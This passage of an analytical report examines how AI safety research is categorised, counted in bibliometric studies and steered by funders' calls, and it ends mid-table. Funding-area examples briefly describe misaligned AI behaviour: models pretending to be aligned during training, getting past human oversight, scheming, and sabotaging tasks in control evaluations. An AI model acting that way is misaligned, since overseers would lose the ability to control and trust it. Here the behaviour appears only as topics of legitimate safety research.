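Suppose a laboratory has ten projects of equal size: three on reward hacking, two on adversarial inputs, two on honesty and three on interpretability. Under the 2021 paper's categories, 30% of this work is alignment. Moving honesty to alignment, as the later website does, raises the figure to 50%. Under Christiano's tree, the figure is 80% if the laboratory treats adversarial inputs as a matter of competence. Under Ji and colleagues' definition, it is 100%. The 2018 and Singapore schemes have no alignment area, so a report based on either might not mention alignment.

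Readers therefore can't conclude that two organizations have different priorities just because they report different amounts of alignment research. They also need to know how each defines it. The comparison is informative when the organization with the broader definition reports the smaller share. Suppose one laboratory reports 20% by a broad definition and another reports 30% by a narrower one that falls entirely within it. The first does proportionally less alignment research by either definition, because narrowing its definition could only lower its figure. This assumes that both figures are shares of the same kind of total, such as all safety research, and that both laboratories count the same thing, whether projects or money.

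A change over time within one body is also informative if its definitions stay the same. For other comparisons, a reader can translate one scheme into the other:

1. Compare what the schemes cover, and set aside work that only one of them includes.
2. Break each heading down into individual projects, because two headings with the same name may cover different work.
3. Find the basis of division in the second scheme and sort every project by it. For a scheme based on causes, ask what went wrong. For one based on defenses, ask what the project would do about it.
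4. Choose a rule for projects that fit two categories, such as going by the main purpose, and work out how much the totals would change under a different rule.

OpenAI's response to the break-in is a useful test of this procedure. The company organized its plan under four headings: security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. The first three correspond roughly to areas in the 2021 scheme, but incident response has no counterpart, so it drops out at step 1. Within OpenAI's alignment heading, using reward models to discourage unsafe behavior stays under alignment. Training agents to withstand manipulation through unverified channels moves to robustness, and audits that look for unknown kinds of misalignment move to monitoring. Counting by OpenAI's headings would therefore show more alignment research at the company than counting by Hendrycks and colleagues' categories.

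## How is published research spread across the categories?

Between 30% and 100% of the imaginary laboratory's ten projects counted as alignment research, depending on the classification scheme. Counts of published papers also vary with the scheme, as well as with which papers researchers include and how they decide whether a paper is about safety. Estimates of safety's share of AI research range from under 1% to more than 8%.

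### How to make a bibliometric map

A bibliometric map shows how publications are distributed across a field. To make one, researchers choose a corpus (the papers they will search), define categories, label the papers and count them, and any of these steps can make the map misleading.

Every corpus leaves something out. Conference proceedings omit blog posts and company reports, and an English-language database omits much Chinese research. Errors in a corpus can also create false trends. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* maps work from 2012 to 2022. Its data at first showed a surprising but spurious fall in recent preprints, and the researchers corrected the published dataset.

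Categories can come from an existing taxonomy or from the papers themselves. The same project used software to group alignment papers by similarity, then described the groups, one of which was value alignment. It offered the result as a baseline for judging schemes such as Christiano's. Grouping by similarity avoids forcing papers into someone's theory of the field, though a person still has to decide what each group has in common.

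Researchers commonly label papers using keywords, citation clusters or trained classifiers. Keywords are easy to check, but general ones match too many papers. CSET's *Who Cares About Trust* found the terms "reliability," "safety" and "robustness" scattered widely across AI research. Citation clusters, which are groups of papers linked by their citations, can pick up relevant papers that never use the expected words, but they also bring in irrelevant papers that cite the same work. A classifier trained on examples that people have labeled reproduces their disagreements and adds errors of its own.

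Those errors matter more when safety papers are rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 AI papers are about safety. A classifier correctly labels 24 of them but also labels 2% of the other 970, or about 19 papers, as safety papers. The total is then 43 instead of 30, and nearly half of those 43 papers are not about safety.

Counting the papers in each category requires a rule for those that fit two. If these papers count in both, the category totals will add up to more than the number of papers.

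### Robustness, interpretability and reward learning

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used CSET's Map of Science, which groups publications by citation, to look for research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. In reward learning, a system learns what its objective should be instead of being given a fixed one. They based the three areas on DeepMind's categories (specification, robustness and assurance) and a funder's list of research topics.

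They first found 42 clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained one of their keywords. After reading 20 to 30 titles from each cluster, they kept 13. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each remaining cluster and dropped any where fewer than 40% of papers seemed relevant. This left eight clusters, with 15,197 papers.

| Area | Clusters | Papers | Share of papers |
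|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 40% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 33% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 27% |

We estimate that about 12,400 to 12,700 of these papers are about safety, based on each cluster's size multiplied by its estimated share of relevant papers. This is a range because the study's main text and appendix give different estimates for two reward-learning clusters.

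For comparison, Toner and Acharya found more than 1.9 million papers in all the clusters where most papers concerned AI. Safety research might therefore have been less than 1% of the total. They add that the clusters they excluded probably also contain relevant papers.

More than 4,400 of the robustness papers belong to one cluster, which deals almost entirely with adversarial examples. Toner and Acharya suggest that the prestige of this topic may have led researchers to neglect related problems. Their search may also have favored the topic. They used "adversarial example" as a keyword but left out "distributional shift," because researchers use that term in many areas of machine learning. Studies of accidental failures would therefore have been harder to find than studies of deliberate attacks.

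Reward learning, the area closest to alignment, was the hardest to classify. Much of the work in its clusters aimed to make robots more responsive to individual users. Toner and Acharya included research on robots that imitate human demonstrations, but considered it a borderline case because teaching a robot to copy a person's movements may or may not help anyone specify a complicated goal.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 accident list, was in a ninth cluster, alongside Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and other works on the future of AI. The study left this cluster out of its eight because it had too few AI papers. Many researchers cite the accident list when they discuss AI risk in general, so a map built from citations can separate it from the technical work it was meant to encourage.

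The United States led in all three areas. Chinese robustness research grew quickly between 2018 and 2020, while the European Union was a close second in interpretability. Toner and Acharya suggest that Europe's 2016 privacy law may be one reason for the EU's position, because it might have required companies to explain automated decisions. CSET substantially updated its map before the study came out, so the original clusters no longer exist in the same form.

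### A broader count

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which maintains a database of more than 280 million scholarly articles together with CSET, uses a much wider definition. The definition in its *How we define AI safety tools* covers research on making AI systems do their intended jobs in real conditions with minimal harmful side effects. That includes robustness, alignment, explainability and monitoring, as well as bias and putting particular ideas of fairness into practice. According to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, some people in the field have criticized the trend toward such a wide definition and others have praised it.

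This definition of safety research normally excludes research agendas, so it might exclude several of the publications that established the field's categories, including the 2016 accident list.

ETO applies its definition with a classifier. As ETO's *Documentation* explains, staff labeled 2,806 articles by hand. When other researchers relabeled 256 of them, they agreed with the first label only 75% of the time. In testing, 73.1% of the articles the classifier flagged were about safety, and it flagged 79.8% of all the safety articles. It may do worse on the whole literature, because ETO took some of the labeled articles from conferences and workshops relevant to safety, so safety research was probably more common among them than among AI articles generally.

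The latest figures come from the *AI safety* page of ETO's Research Almanac and cover English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. The 11,829 safety articles with an American author make up 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 overall. A similar calculation from ETO's figures for AI as a whole gives about 1.84 million articles, so safety is roughly 3% of AI research by this definition. The last column of the table compares each country's safety articles with its own AI articles.

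| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth over the period | Share of the country's AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 4.5% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 1.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 3.9% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 3.2% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 1.2% |

Carnegie Mellon University published the most safety articles of any university, with 646, followed by Tsinghua University with 588. The Chinese Academy of Sciences published 494. China's figures should be read with particular caution because the database leaves out articles with neither an English title nor an English abstract.

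Comparisons between editions of the Almanac can also mislead. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which used data for 2018 to 2023, counted about 45,000 safety articles, or 2% of AI research, and reported growth of 312%. It credited about 13,500 of the articles (30%) to American authors. The newer edition covers a period one year later and shows growing American output, yet it credits American authors with fewer articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions improvements to its data on authors' affiliations, which are a more likely explanation than a real decline.

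ETO's tables divide safety research by country and institution but not by category, so they don't show how much of the growth was in alignment and how much in, say, bias or explainability.

### The newest count by category

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, covers every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, except NeurIPS 2026, which has not yet taken place. A language model classified 55,794 papers by title and abstract and labeled 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The yearly share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026.

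| Category | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Eleven smaller categories | 267 | 11% |

Adversarial robustness was the largest category from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. The smaller categories include monitoring, with 53 papers, scheming and deception, with 34, and control, with nine.

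This count uses a much narrower definition of safety than ETO. It puts fairness in a separate class, along with much work on truthfulness, reliability and explainability. It includes only 114 safety papers from 2019 through 2022, fewer than 3% of the number in CSET's main cluster on adversarial examples. CSET searched far more publications over a longer period, but the narrower definition probably also explains much of the difference. A paper about a misread photograph counts as robustness research in CSET's study, while the newer count covers safety work related to advanced AI and misalignment.

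Changes in vocabulary may explain part of the steep growth. Papers from 2019 seldom used today's terms, so a language model reading only abstracts could have missed older research on the same problems. The jump from 101 papers in 2023 to 370 in 2024 is harder to explain this way, because the vocabulary changed much less in a single year.

Most of the new work comes from researchers outside the organizations that specialize in safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organization, training program or funder on the list used for the count. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. The specialists increased their output, but other researchers increased theirs faster.

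### The same 100 papers under two definitions

The number of alignment papers in this conference count depends on the definition of alignment. A narrow definition might include only research on training a system to do what people want. A broad one, following Ji and colleagues, would also include robustness, interpretability and ways to check a system's behavior.

| Type of paper | Papers | Alignment, narrow definition | Alignment, broad definition |
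|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Alignment training | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Adversarial robustness | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Red-teaming | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Safeguards | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Scalable oversight | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Other | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Total | 100 | 27 | 100 |

The share of these papers that counts as alignment is 27% under a narrow definition and 100% under a broad one. The classification of interpretability makes the largest difference. Counting it as a tool for inner alignment, as Christiano's tree allows, raises the narrow figure to 55% with no other changes.

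The narrow figure is also uncertain, because some papers on alignment training may be about making a chatbot more pleasant to use. If a strict reader removed half of them, alignment's share would fall to 17%.

The share also depends on which papers are counted as safety research. If someone using a definition as broad as ETO's added 100 papers on fairness and general explainability, the narrow share would drop from 27% to 13.5%, even though the amount of alignment research hadn't changed. A reported fall in alignment's share could therefore be due entirely to a broader definition of safety.

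### Papers from three companies

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a smaller 2024 map by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. IAPS looked for research on developing systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks of misuse or accidents.

The study sorted the companies' 80 papers into nine approaches. It also listed two newer approaches that universities and civil society groups had explored but that appeared in none of the companies' papers. Using only categories found in the papers would have missed these gaps. The nine approaches average about nine papers each, so one productive team could change how an approach ranks, and such small numbers are weak evidence about a company's priorities.

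IAPS's definition includes misuse, which the 2016 accident list leaves out, and doesn't separately require that a paper be about alignment. A paper on keeping a model from helping an attacker could therefore count alongside one on giving the model better goals.

The 2026 conference count has newer figures for the same companies, though it covers different years and only three conferences. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 safety papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51. If each paper counts only for the organization that led it, Google DeepMind has 42, fewer than MATS, a training program for safety researchers, with 48, and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, with 46.

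Counting every affiliation shows how widely a company's researchers take part, while counting only the lead organization comes closer to showing who started the work. The people who did the counting applied the rule more loosely to organizations that are not companies, which they say raised Mila's total relative to those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Safety and ethics

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) counted collaborations as well as papers. They use "alignment" for a larger project that includes both safety and ethics. This reverses the 2021 scheme, in which alignment is one part of safety. In their account, safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice and ask whose values a system serves.

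Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. A search for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords narrowed these to 11,831. In a test, the search found about 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers but also returned many false matches, so they had a language model check the results. They labeled the remaining 6,442 papers by the keywords each contained: 2,874 as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics and 609 as mixed.

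The nearly equal totals depend partly on the choice of conferences. The two that specialize in the ethics and social effects of AI supplied 1,349 of the papers, while the one that specializes in secure and trustworthy machine learning supplied 112. The keyword lists also put some closely related terms in different categories, such as "AI transparency" under safety and "transparency" under ethics.

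Safety and ethics researchers mostly write with others in their own area. Roytburg and Miller report that among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. The separate figures for the two communities are both lower, at 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, presumably because the calculations treat authors with mixed records differently.

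Roytburg and Miller call the division a schism, but some of their results suggest a milder separation. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had a mixed record. The paper also meas
 how many pairs of researchers were connected by a chain of at most five collaborations. Among pairs with one person from each community, 16.9% were connected, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels had been random. Only 15.0% of pairs within ethics were connected, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly less connected to one another than to safety researchers.

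Roytburg and Miller also argue that the link between the communities is fragile because it depends on a few people. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. (The abstract says 5% of papers, but the results are about authors.) When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from how researchers collaborate in general, with a few prolific people linked to many others, rather than from the division between safety and ethics.

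Safety researchers may be more divided than the topics they study. Researchers who systematically reviewed mostly peer-reviewed safety papers found much work on immediate, practical problems, including adversarial robustness and interpretability. They object to the view that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They think this view can exclude people who approach safety in other ways, mislead the public about the field's work, and make people who doubt the predictions of catastrophe resist safety measures.

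Both findings can be true, because a hospital team that tests its ranking system on unusual patients and a team that studies deception in advanced models may work on related problems without writing a paper together. The choice of peer-reviewed papers also affects the results. Much research on catastrophic risk appears in preprints and online posts, so a review that included more of these would probably find a larger share of work on existential risk.

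### What a count leaves out

The number of papers in a category doesn't show how important it is. A topic may attract many papers because it has public datasets, clear scores and cheap experiments, while an equally serious problem may attract few because nobody knows how to test a solution. A category may also be small because it is new or because its researchers publish elsewhere. Many safety researchers publish in workshops, reports and online posts, so the count of nine conference papers on control doesn't show that researchers consider control unimportant.

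Counting papers also gives each one equal weight, though a five-year project may produce one paper while ten small variations on an attack produce ten. Citation counts partly correct for this. ETO found that the average safety article had 28 citations in its data for 2018 to 2023, compared with 16 for the average AI article. But a paper in a crowded area has more potential citers, and researchers also cite work to criticize it.

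Unpublished company work is the hardest gap to fill. ETO warns that commercial research may never appear in public, and that nobody can tell how much of it exists or how it would change the totals. A company that improves its monitoring but publishes nothing adds no papers to the count, and if a company stops publishing such work, its total would fall even if it had doubled its safety team. Data on staff numbers, spending and computing time would help show whether a company has stopped doing safety research or only stopped publishing it.

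## Have funders' categories shaped what gets researched?

Grant programs affect which projects researchers can start, well before any results appear in publication counts. A scientist who needs money to pay for computing time or a doctoral student has to describe the work in terms a program accepts. If no category fits, the scientist can change the project, reword the proposal or give up.

Suppose two teams want to study an AI system that ranks patients in a hospital queue. One asks why the system misjudges patients with unfamiliar diseases, and the other studies patients who learn which phrases move them up the queue. In 2023, a US government program on safe AI would have considered the first proposal but rejected the second, because the program excluded research on adversaries. In 2025, a private funder's call for proposals excluded ordinary mistakes from one of its favored areas, so the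 first team could not have applied in that area.

Categories can also influence people who never apply for funding. A student new to the field may treat a funder's list as a guide to what counts as safety research. A program's scope affects which experts review its proposals, and later programs may reuse its headings.

A match between a funder's categories and later papers doesn't prove that the funder caused the papers, because funders often get their categories from researchers. Suppose a funder names honesty in its call for proposals, and papers on honesty rise from 20 a year to 60. If papers on a similar topic that it didn't name rise from 20 to 50, most of the increase would probably have happened anyway. A better test is to compare applicants who barely won a grant with those who barely missed one, since the two groups should have had similar plans. If the winners worked on the named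 topic much more often afterward, the money affected what they studied.

Even that comparison would measure the effect of a grant, not the effect of the funder's category. Measuring the category's effect would require knowing what applicants had planned to research before they read the call for proposals. Otherwise, a researcher who relabels an old project to fit the category looks the same as one who starts a new project because of it.

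### Early grants

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) selected 37 research teams to receive about $7 million for "keeping AI robust and beneficial," as Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. Most of the money came from Elon Musk. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, and its staff worked closely with FLI while proposals came in and reviewers assessed them.

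The call separated research projects from new centers for policy and forecasting, but it did not divide safety into technical areas. The winners worked in computer science, law, policy and economics, among other fields. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* mentions $1.5 million for a center run by Oxford and Cambridge and $136,000 for a study of how to keep AI weapons under human control.

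The aim of FLI's grant program repeats the title of the 2015 research priorities, and the two cover much the same fields. Max Tegmark co-wrote the priorities and also announced the grants, in *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015). Because the agenda and the grants had a common source, their overlap doesn't show that either changed what anyone else wanted to study. FLI received almost 300 proposals, and the later work of the 260 or so unsuccessful teams would be better evidence of such a change.

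Open Philanthropy's 2021 call had narrower categories and used the word "alignment." Beckstead and Bergal, who wrote its account of the risks, worried that AI systems more capable than people would acquire undesirable objectives and seek power. The call defined alignment as creating systems more capable than their designers "that robustly try to do what their designers intended." This is close to Christiano's narrow sense but also requires the system to keep trying in unfamiliar conditions.

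Applicants could request up to $1 million over two years for work in one of four directions: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and truthful and honest AI. They also had to explain how success would help prevent the failures that concerned the funder, so a team studying misread X-rays could not qualify just by calling its work interpretability.

Researchers helped write these categories. The index to the call, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021), lists Jacob Steinhardt as a co-author of the direction on measuring risks and Owain Evans as a co-author of the one on honesty. Steinhardt had also co-written the 2021 ML safety scheme, posted a month earlier, which put honesty under monitoring, whereas the funder put it under alignment. Open Philanthropy also asked readers of the Alignment Forum to comment on a draft, but warned that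 it was unlikely to add or remove directions at that stage.

The grants eventually came to $16,604,737, according to *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, a page published by Good Ventures, the foundation that provided much of Open Philanthropy's money. The page lists 24 recipients: eight in truthful and honest AI, seven in human feedback, six in interpretability, two in measuring and forecasting risks, and one under "other." An earlier version, published by Open Philanthropy under the same title, gives a total of $14,459,002 and a slightly different set of names, so neither list is necessarily complete.

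The category "measuring and forecasting risks" came first on the funder's list but has only two named recipients. Either few people applied or few of their proposals were good enough, so listing a topic first doesn't guarantee that a funder will find researchers for it.

Interpretability did better, but some recipients of its funding were already working on the subject. David Bau, for example, had co-written a well-known method for interpreting image-recognition networks in 2017. He later received a further $562,128 through his university to study large language models. The money may have let him do more of this work, or do it sooner.

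### A federal program for robustness and monitoring

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation, with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, opened a program that resembled the 2021 ML safety scheme more than the 2021 alignment call. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes safety as making systems robust to extreme events and monitoring them for anomalous and unsafe behavior. It mentions tail risks and "unknown unknowns," two of the hazards that Hendrycks and colleagues list. It also rules out research that improves safety mainly by making a system more accurate, much as the Center for AI Safety does for its own work.

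These similarities suggest that the scheme influenced the program, but they don't prove it, because safety engineers used most of this vocabulary long before 2021. Unlike the scheme, the program excludes defense against adversaries, which is about half of what Hendrycks and colleagues mean by robustness.

NSF planned to spend $20 million on the program over two years, making about nine awards a year. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the program. Open Philanthropy employees could not take part in any proposal.

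The application rules probably influenced the research as much as the categories did. Each proposal needed a safety plan stating the conditions under which the system would be safe, and a way to validate that claim by experiment. NSF returned unread any proposal that lacked these sections. Researchers in control theory and formal verification already write this way. Someone studying whether a language model deceives its users would find it much harder to state such a guarantee.

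In June 2024, NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects (Cooper, 2024), including a safety supervisor for robots at Princeton, stress tests for self-driving cars at the University of Virginia, and work on power systems at Virginia Tech and Berkeley. NSF describes two of the 11 as research on generative AI. Only one summary, for a project at UCLA and the University of Illinois, mentions aligning systems with human values.

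The same private funder had supported two programs within about two years that produced very different research. The alignment call funded mainly work on language models and interpretability, while the call on robustness and monitoring funded mainly work on robots, vehicles and reinforcement learning. This is some of the better evidence that a program's framing matters. But NSF accepted only US institutions and reached engineering departments that may never have seen the earlier call, so the difference could come from who heard about each program rather than from how it was framed.

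NSF has since closed the program, which its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page lists as archived. The closure makes it possible to test the program's effects. If the grantees return to ordinary robotics when the money runs out, the program probably changed what they studied only while it was funding them.

### Twenty-one areas and no alignment group

Open Philanthropy's next large call was much more specific. The funder planned to spend roughly $40 million in five months on 21 research areas. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) sorts these into five groups, with stars on the eight areas it was most eager to fund and daggers on three where proposals faced a high bar.

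| Group | Areas | Favored | High bar | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | Testing whether misaligned systems could get past human oversight |
| Sophisticated misbehavior in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 | Finding out when a model pretends to be aligned during training |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 | Using a model's internal activity to detect harmful actions |
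| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | Estimating the chance of bad behavior too rare to appear in tests |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | New ideas for aligning superintelligent systems |

None of the groups is called alignment, although misalignment is the reason for the whole call. Open Philanthropy wanted to prepare for AI systems that "might pursue goals that no one gave them and harm people in the process." The entire $40 million could therefore count as alignment spending if classified by motive, but none of it would if classified by group name.

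One favored area combines jailbreaks with unintentional misalignment, in which a model breaks its developer's rules without anyone asking it to. The 2016 accident list would include unintentional misalignment but exclude jailbreaks as a security problem. Open Philanthropy (2025) grouped the two in its guide to the 21 areas because both kinds of research look for inputs that make a model violate its developer's specifications, and both show how well training has instilled those rules.

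Within this area, Open Philanthropy wanted "competent violations," where a model skillfully pursues a goal that its developer tried to forbid. It excluded hallucinations, misunderstandings and other mistakes because it expected them to become rarer as models improved. This made the boundary between alignment and competence in Christiano's tree a condition for funding. The guide also favors violations that nobody tried to provoke, so jailbreaks fall under the same heading but have lower priority.

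Other rules separate projects that would be complementary under the 2021 scheme. To qualify under "alternatives to adversarial training," a method had to improve the model itself. A team that added a second model to catch bad answers would have had to apply elsewhere, probably under control evaluations, in which one team plays a misaligned AI trying to sabotage a task and another tries to get useful work out of it without being sabotaged. Unlearning methods had to be tested against an attacker with full access to the model's parameters. Earlier work had found that supposedly forgotten information was still in the model, so a weaker test would have made many methods look successful.

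Open Philanthropy wrote that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with," and did not claim that it had found the most important problems. It was also willing to fund some work outside the list. Choosing familiar areas is practical, because evaluators are likely to pick bad projects in fields they don't understand, but it also tends to favor research that already has a following.

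The marks partly conflict with the call's second motive, which was to find safety techniques that would still work on superintelligent systems. Open Philanthropy doubted that any existing technique would, and thought the problem seemed to require fundamental research. Yet it set a high bar for new approaches to aligning superintelligence, the only area named for that goal. It may have expected many weak proposals on such an open-ended topic. Even so, a researcher choosing between this work and experiments on current models would have had a clear reason to prefer the experiments.

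### From topics to founders

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its funding for technical safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The letter attributes the increase partly to the call. These totals cover all the funder's technical safety work, so they don't show how much went to each of the 21 areas or whether the starred ones received the most.

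The letter also gives a reason to doubt that the categories were the main influence on what got researched. By early 2025, better AI models had made safety experiments easier, and the funder concluded that progress now depended mainly on money and people. Better models would have attracted researchers to these topics even without a call. If better models prompted both the call and the research, the two would have appeared together even if neither caused the other.

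Funding has grown sharply since then. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and more than $1 billion expected in 2026. These figures are larger than those in the letter because they cover more kinds of work. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

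Much of this money goes to organizations, which then choose their own topics. The largest grant is $160 million, four times the expected spending on all 21 areas in the 2025 call, and is for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* looks for founders of new AI safety organizations, and compares the institutions it hopes they will build to those that investigate aviation incidents and regulate medical trials.

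Redwood's case suggests that researchers and funders influence each other. Redwood's researchers pioneered control evaluations, and Open Philanthropy then made such evaluations a favored area in a 2025 call for proposals, citing Redwood's work as the model. The funder, since renamed, is now paying Redwood to expand. Any other teams that took up control evaluations because of the call would have been following the funder.

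MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a placement at the funder that may include writing part of a future call, which usually involves a long literature review and conversations with many outside experts. In a letter, Coefficient Giving's CEO warns against the "strategic funder" who treats grantees almost as subcontractors. A funder can reduce that danger by funding organizations more generously and dictating fewer topics, but it still decides whose judgment to trust.

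### Other programs

Some programs also used the 2021 ML safety scheme, on a much smaller scale. The Center for AI Safety built an introductory course around its four headings of robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. In 2022 the center helped run a workshop at the NeurIPS conference that invited papers under the same headings and offered $100,000 in prizes. The center's SafeBench competition offered $250,000 for new safety benchmarks, keeping the first three headings but replacing systemic safety with "safety applications." Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) recommended SafeBench to applicants as another source of money.

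These programs are the clearest case of a taxonomy being used to direct work, because entrants had to fit its headings. The prizes were too small to support much research, so any large effect would have come through the course, by teaching students to think of alignment as one of four areas. Testing that would require comparing the students' later work with that of similar people who learned the field another way.

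The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) named a whole funding program after alignment. It opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from the government and partners including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, and offered grants of up to £1 million. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, with OpenAI and Microsoft among the new backers, and AISI had chosen 60 projects in eight countries.

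Many of the Alignment Project's research areas are academic disciplines, such as complexity theory, game theory, learning theory and cognitive science, while others are familiar safety topics, including interpretability and monitoring. A list of disciplines may attract newcomers better than a list of AI failures, because an economist who has never heard of reward hacking can still see where to apply. Grouping by discipline also makes the grants hard to compare with those of other programs, since a project filed under game theory might concern honesty, oversight or competition among AI systems.

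Companies have paid for research under another set of headings. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, issued calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million in grants to 11 recipients. One of them, Apollo Research, was to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents. That project would count as alignment research by motive, though none of the calls has "alignment" in its title.

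### What experts would choose

A 2025 survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy gives an outside standard for judging funders' choices. The institute asked 53 specialists to rate research areas from a list of 105 for importance and tractability, then combined the two ratings into a ranking. Forecasting what AI systems will be able to do came first. Most of the top ten areas concerned tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The specialists generally preferred practical evaluation and monitoring to theory.

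This has no close match in the 2025 call, because none of the call's five groups is about forecasting or dangerous capabilities. However, Open Philanthropy had launched a separate call for better capability evaluations, so looking only at the 2025 call's 21 areas would make the funder seem to neglect work it was paying for. It also handled governance separately, and *Request for Proposals* lists a Coefficient Giving call on that subject with a deadline in January 2026. The survey and the funder agree more closely about experiments on deception and oversight, and both give theory a smaller role.

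The ranking is too imprecise for fine comparisons. Few people know 105 research areas well, and with only 53 respondents, one or two ratings could move an area several places. A high rating also doesn't mean an area needs more money. The experts might rate interpretability as important and still think its best projects already have funding.

Agreement between specialists and grant evaluators does not show who influenced whom. Both groups read the same papers, and some specialists receive grants from the funders whose choices we might check against their opinions.

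### How strong is the causal case?

A few funders are large enough to steer the field. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest that relies partly on guesses, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million for AI safety in 2025, more than 70% of the total for all the funders listed. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that a tiny number of advisers are a bottleneck for most of the available money, though its author was recruiting grantmakers for Coefficient Giving at the time. Some money never goes through an open call. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has distributed grants from a $12 million fund provided by Open Philanthropy, and *Grantmaking* explains that FAR.AI can consider only researchers whom experts nominate.

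There is good evidence that money from these programs increased the amount of safety research, since salaries and computing time let people do work they otherwise could not. The evidence that categories changed which topics people studied is much weaker. In 2021 and 2025, researchers had already begun studying the topics the funder chose, and they often helped choose them. Some of the money went to people who were working on those topics anyway.

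The growth in published safety research also limits how much influence funders can claim, because most of the new conference papers come from authors with no known link to the field's specialist organizations or funders. Funders may have influenced some of these authors indirectly, by making a topic respectable or paying for an early paper that others followed. But most of these authors could just as easily have been responding to better models or to their employers' needs.

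I expect categories to matter most for people without settled plans, such as students and researchers moving in from other fields. Open Philanthropy reported in 2025 that many researchers had switched into safety and produced useful work, but it didn't say how many switched because of a particular call. It has unusually good data for finding out, because applicants submitted 300-word summaries before writing full proposals. It could compare what similar applicants did after it accepted some and rejected others, and check whether people who first proposed work in a daggered area moved to a starred one.

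## What do the schemes keep leaving out?

A topic missing from every taxonomy may attract fewer people and less money. But authors leave topics out for different reasons, sometimes deliberately.

Authors rule a topic out when they name it and give a reason for leaving it to others. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper does this with structural risks, on the grounds that a single developer can do little about them. Authors merely mention a topic when they bring it up but propose no research on it. Hendrycks and colleagues did this in 2021 when they suggested that systemic safety might come to include ML that helps people cooperate. A topic is absent when it appears nowhere in a scheme's headings, list of problems or statement of scope. The rest of the text doesn't count, because a long survey may mention almost anything in passing.

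When the authors give a reason for excluding a topic, readers can dispute it, and even a mention shows that the authors knew about the topic. If a taxonomy never mentions the topic, the omission is harder to interpret, because the authors may have overlooked the topic or assumed it belonged to another field.

The table applies the test to five topics that critics often say are missing. "Covered" means a scheme proposes research on the topic. The entries for DeepMind's 2018 categories are based on the research areas the 2019 ICLR workshop listed under them.

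| Scheme | Whose values to serve | Many AI systems | Organizations | Gradual harm | AI welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident list, 2016 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Ruled out, as policy | Absent |
| DeepMind, 2018 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
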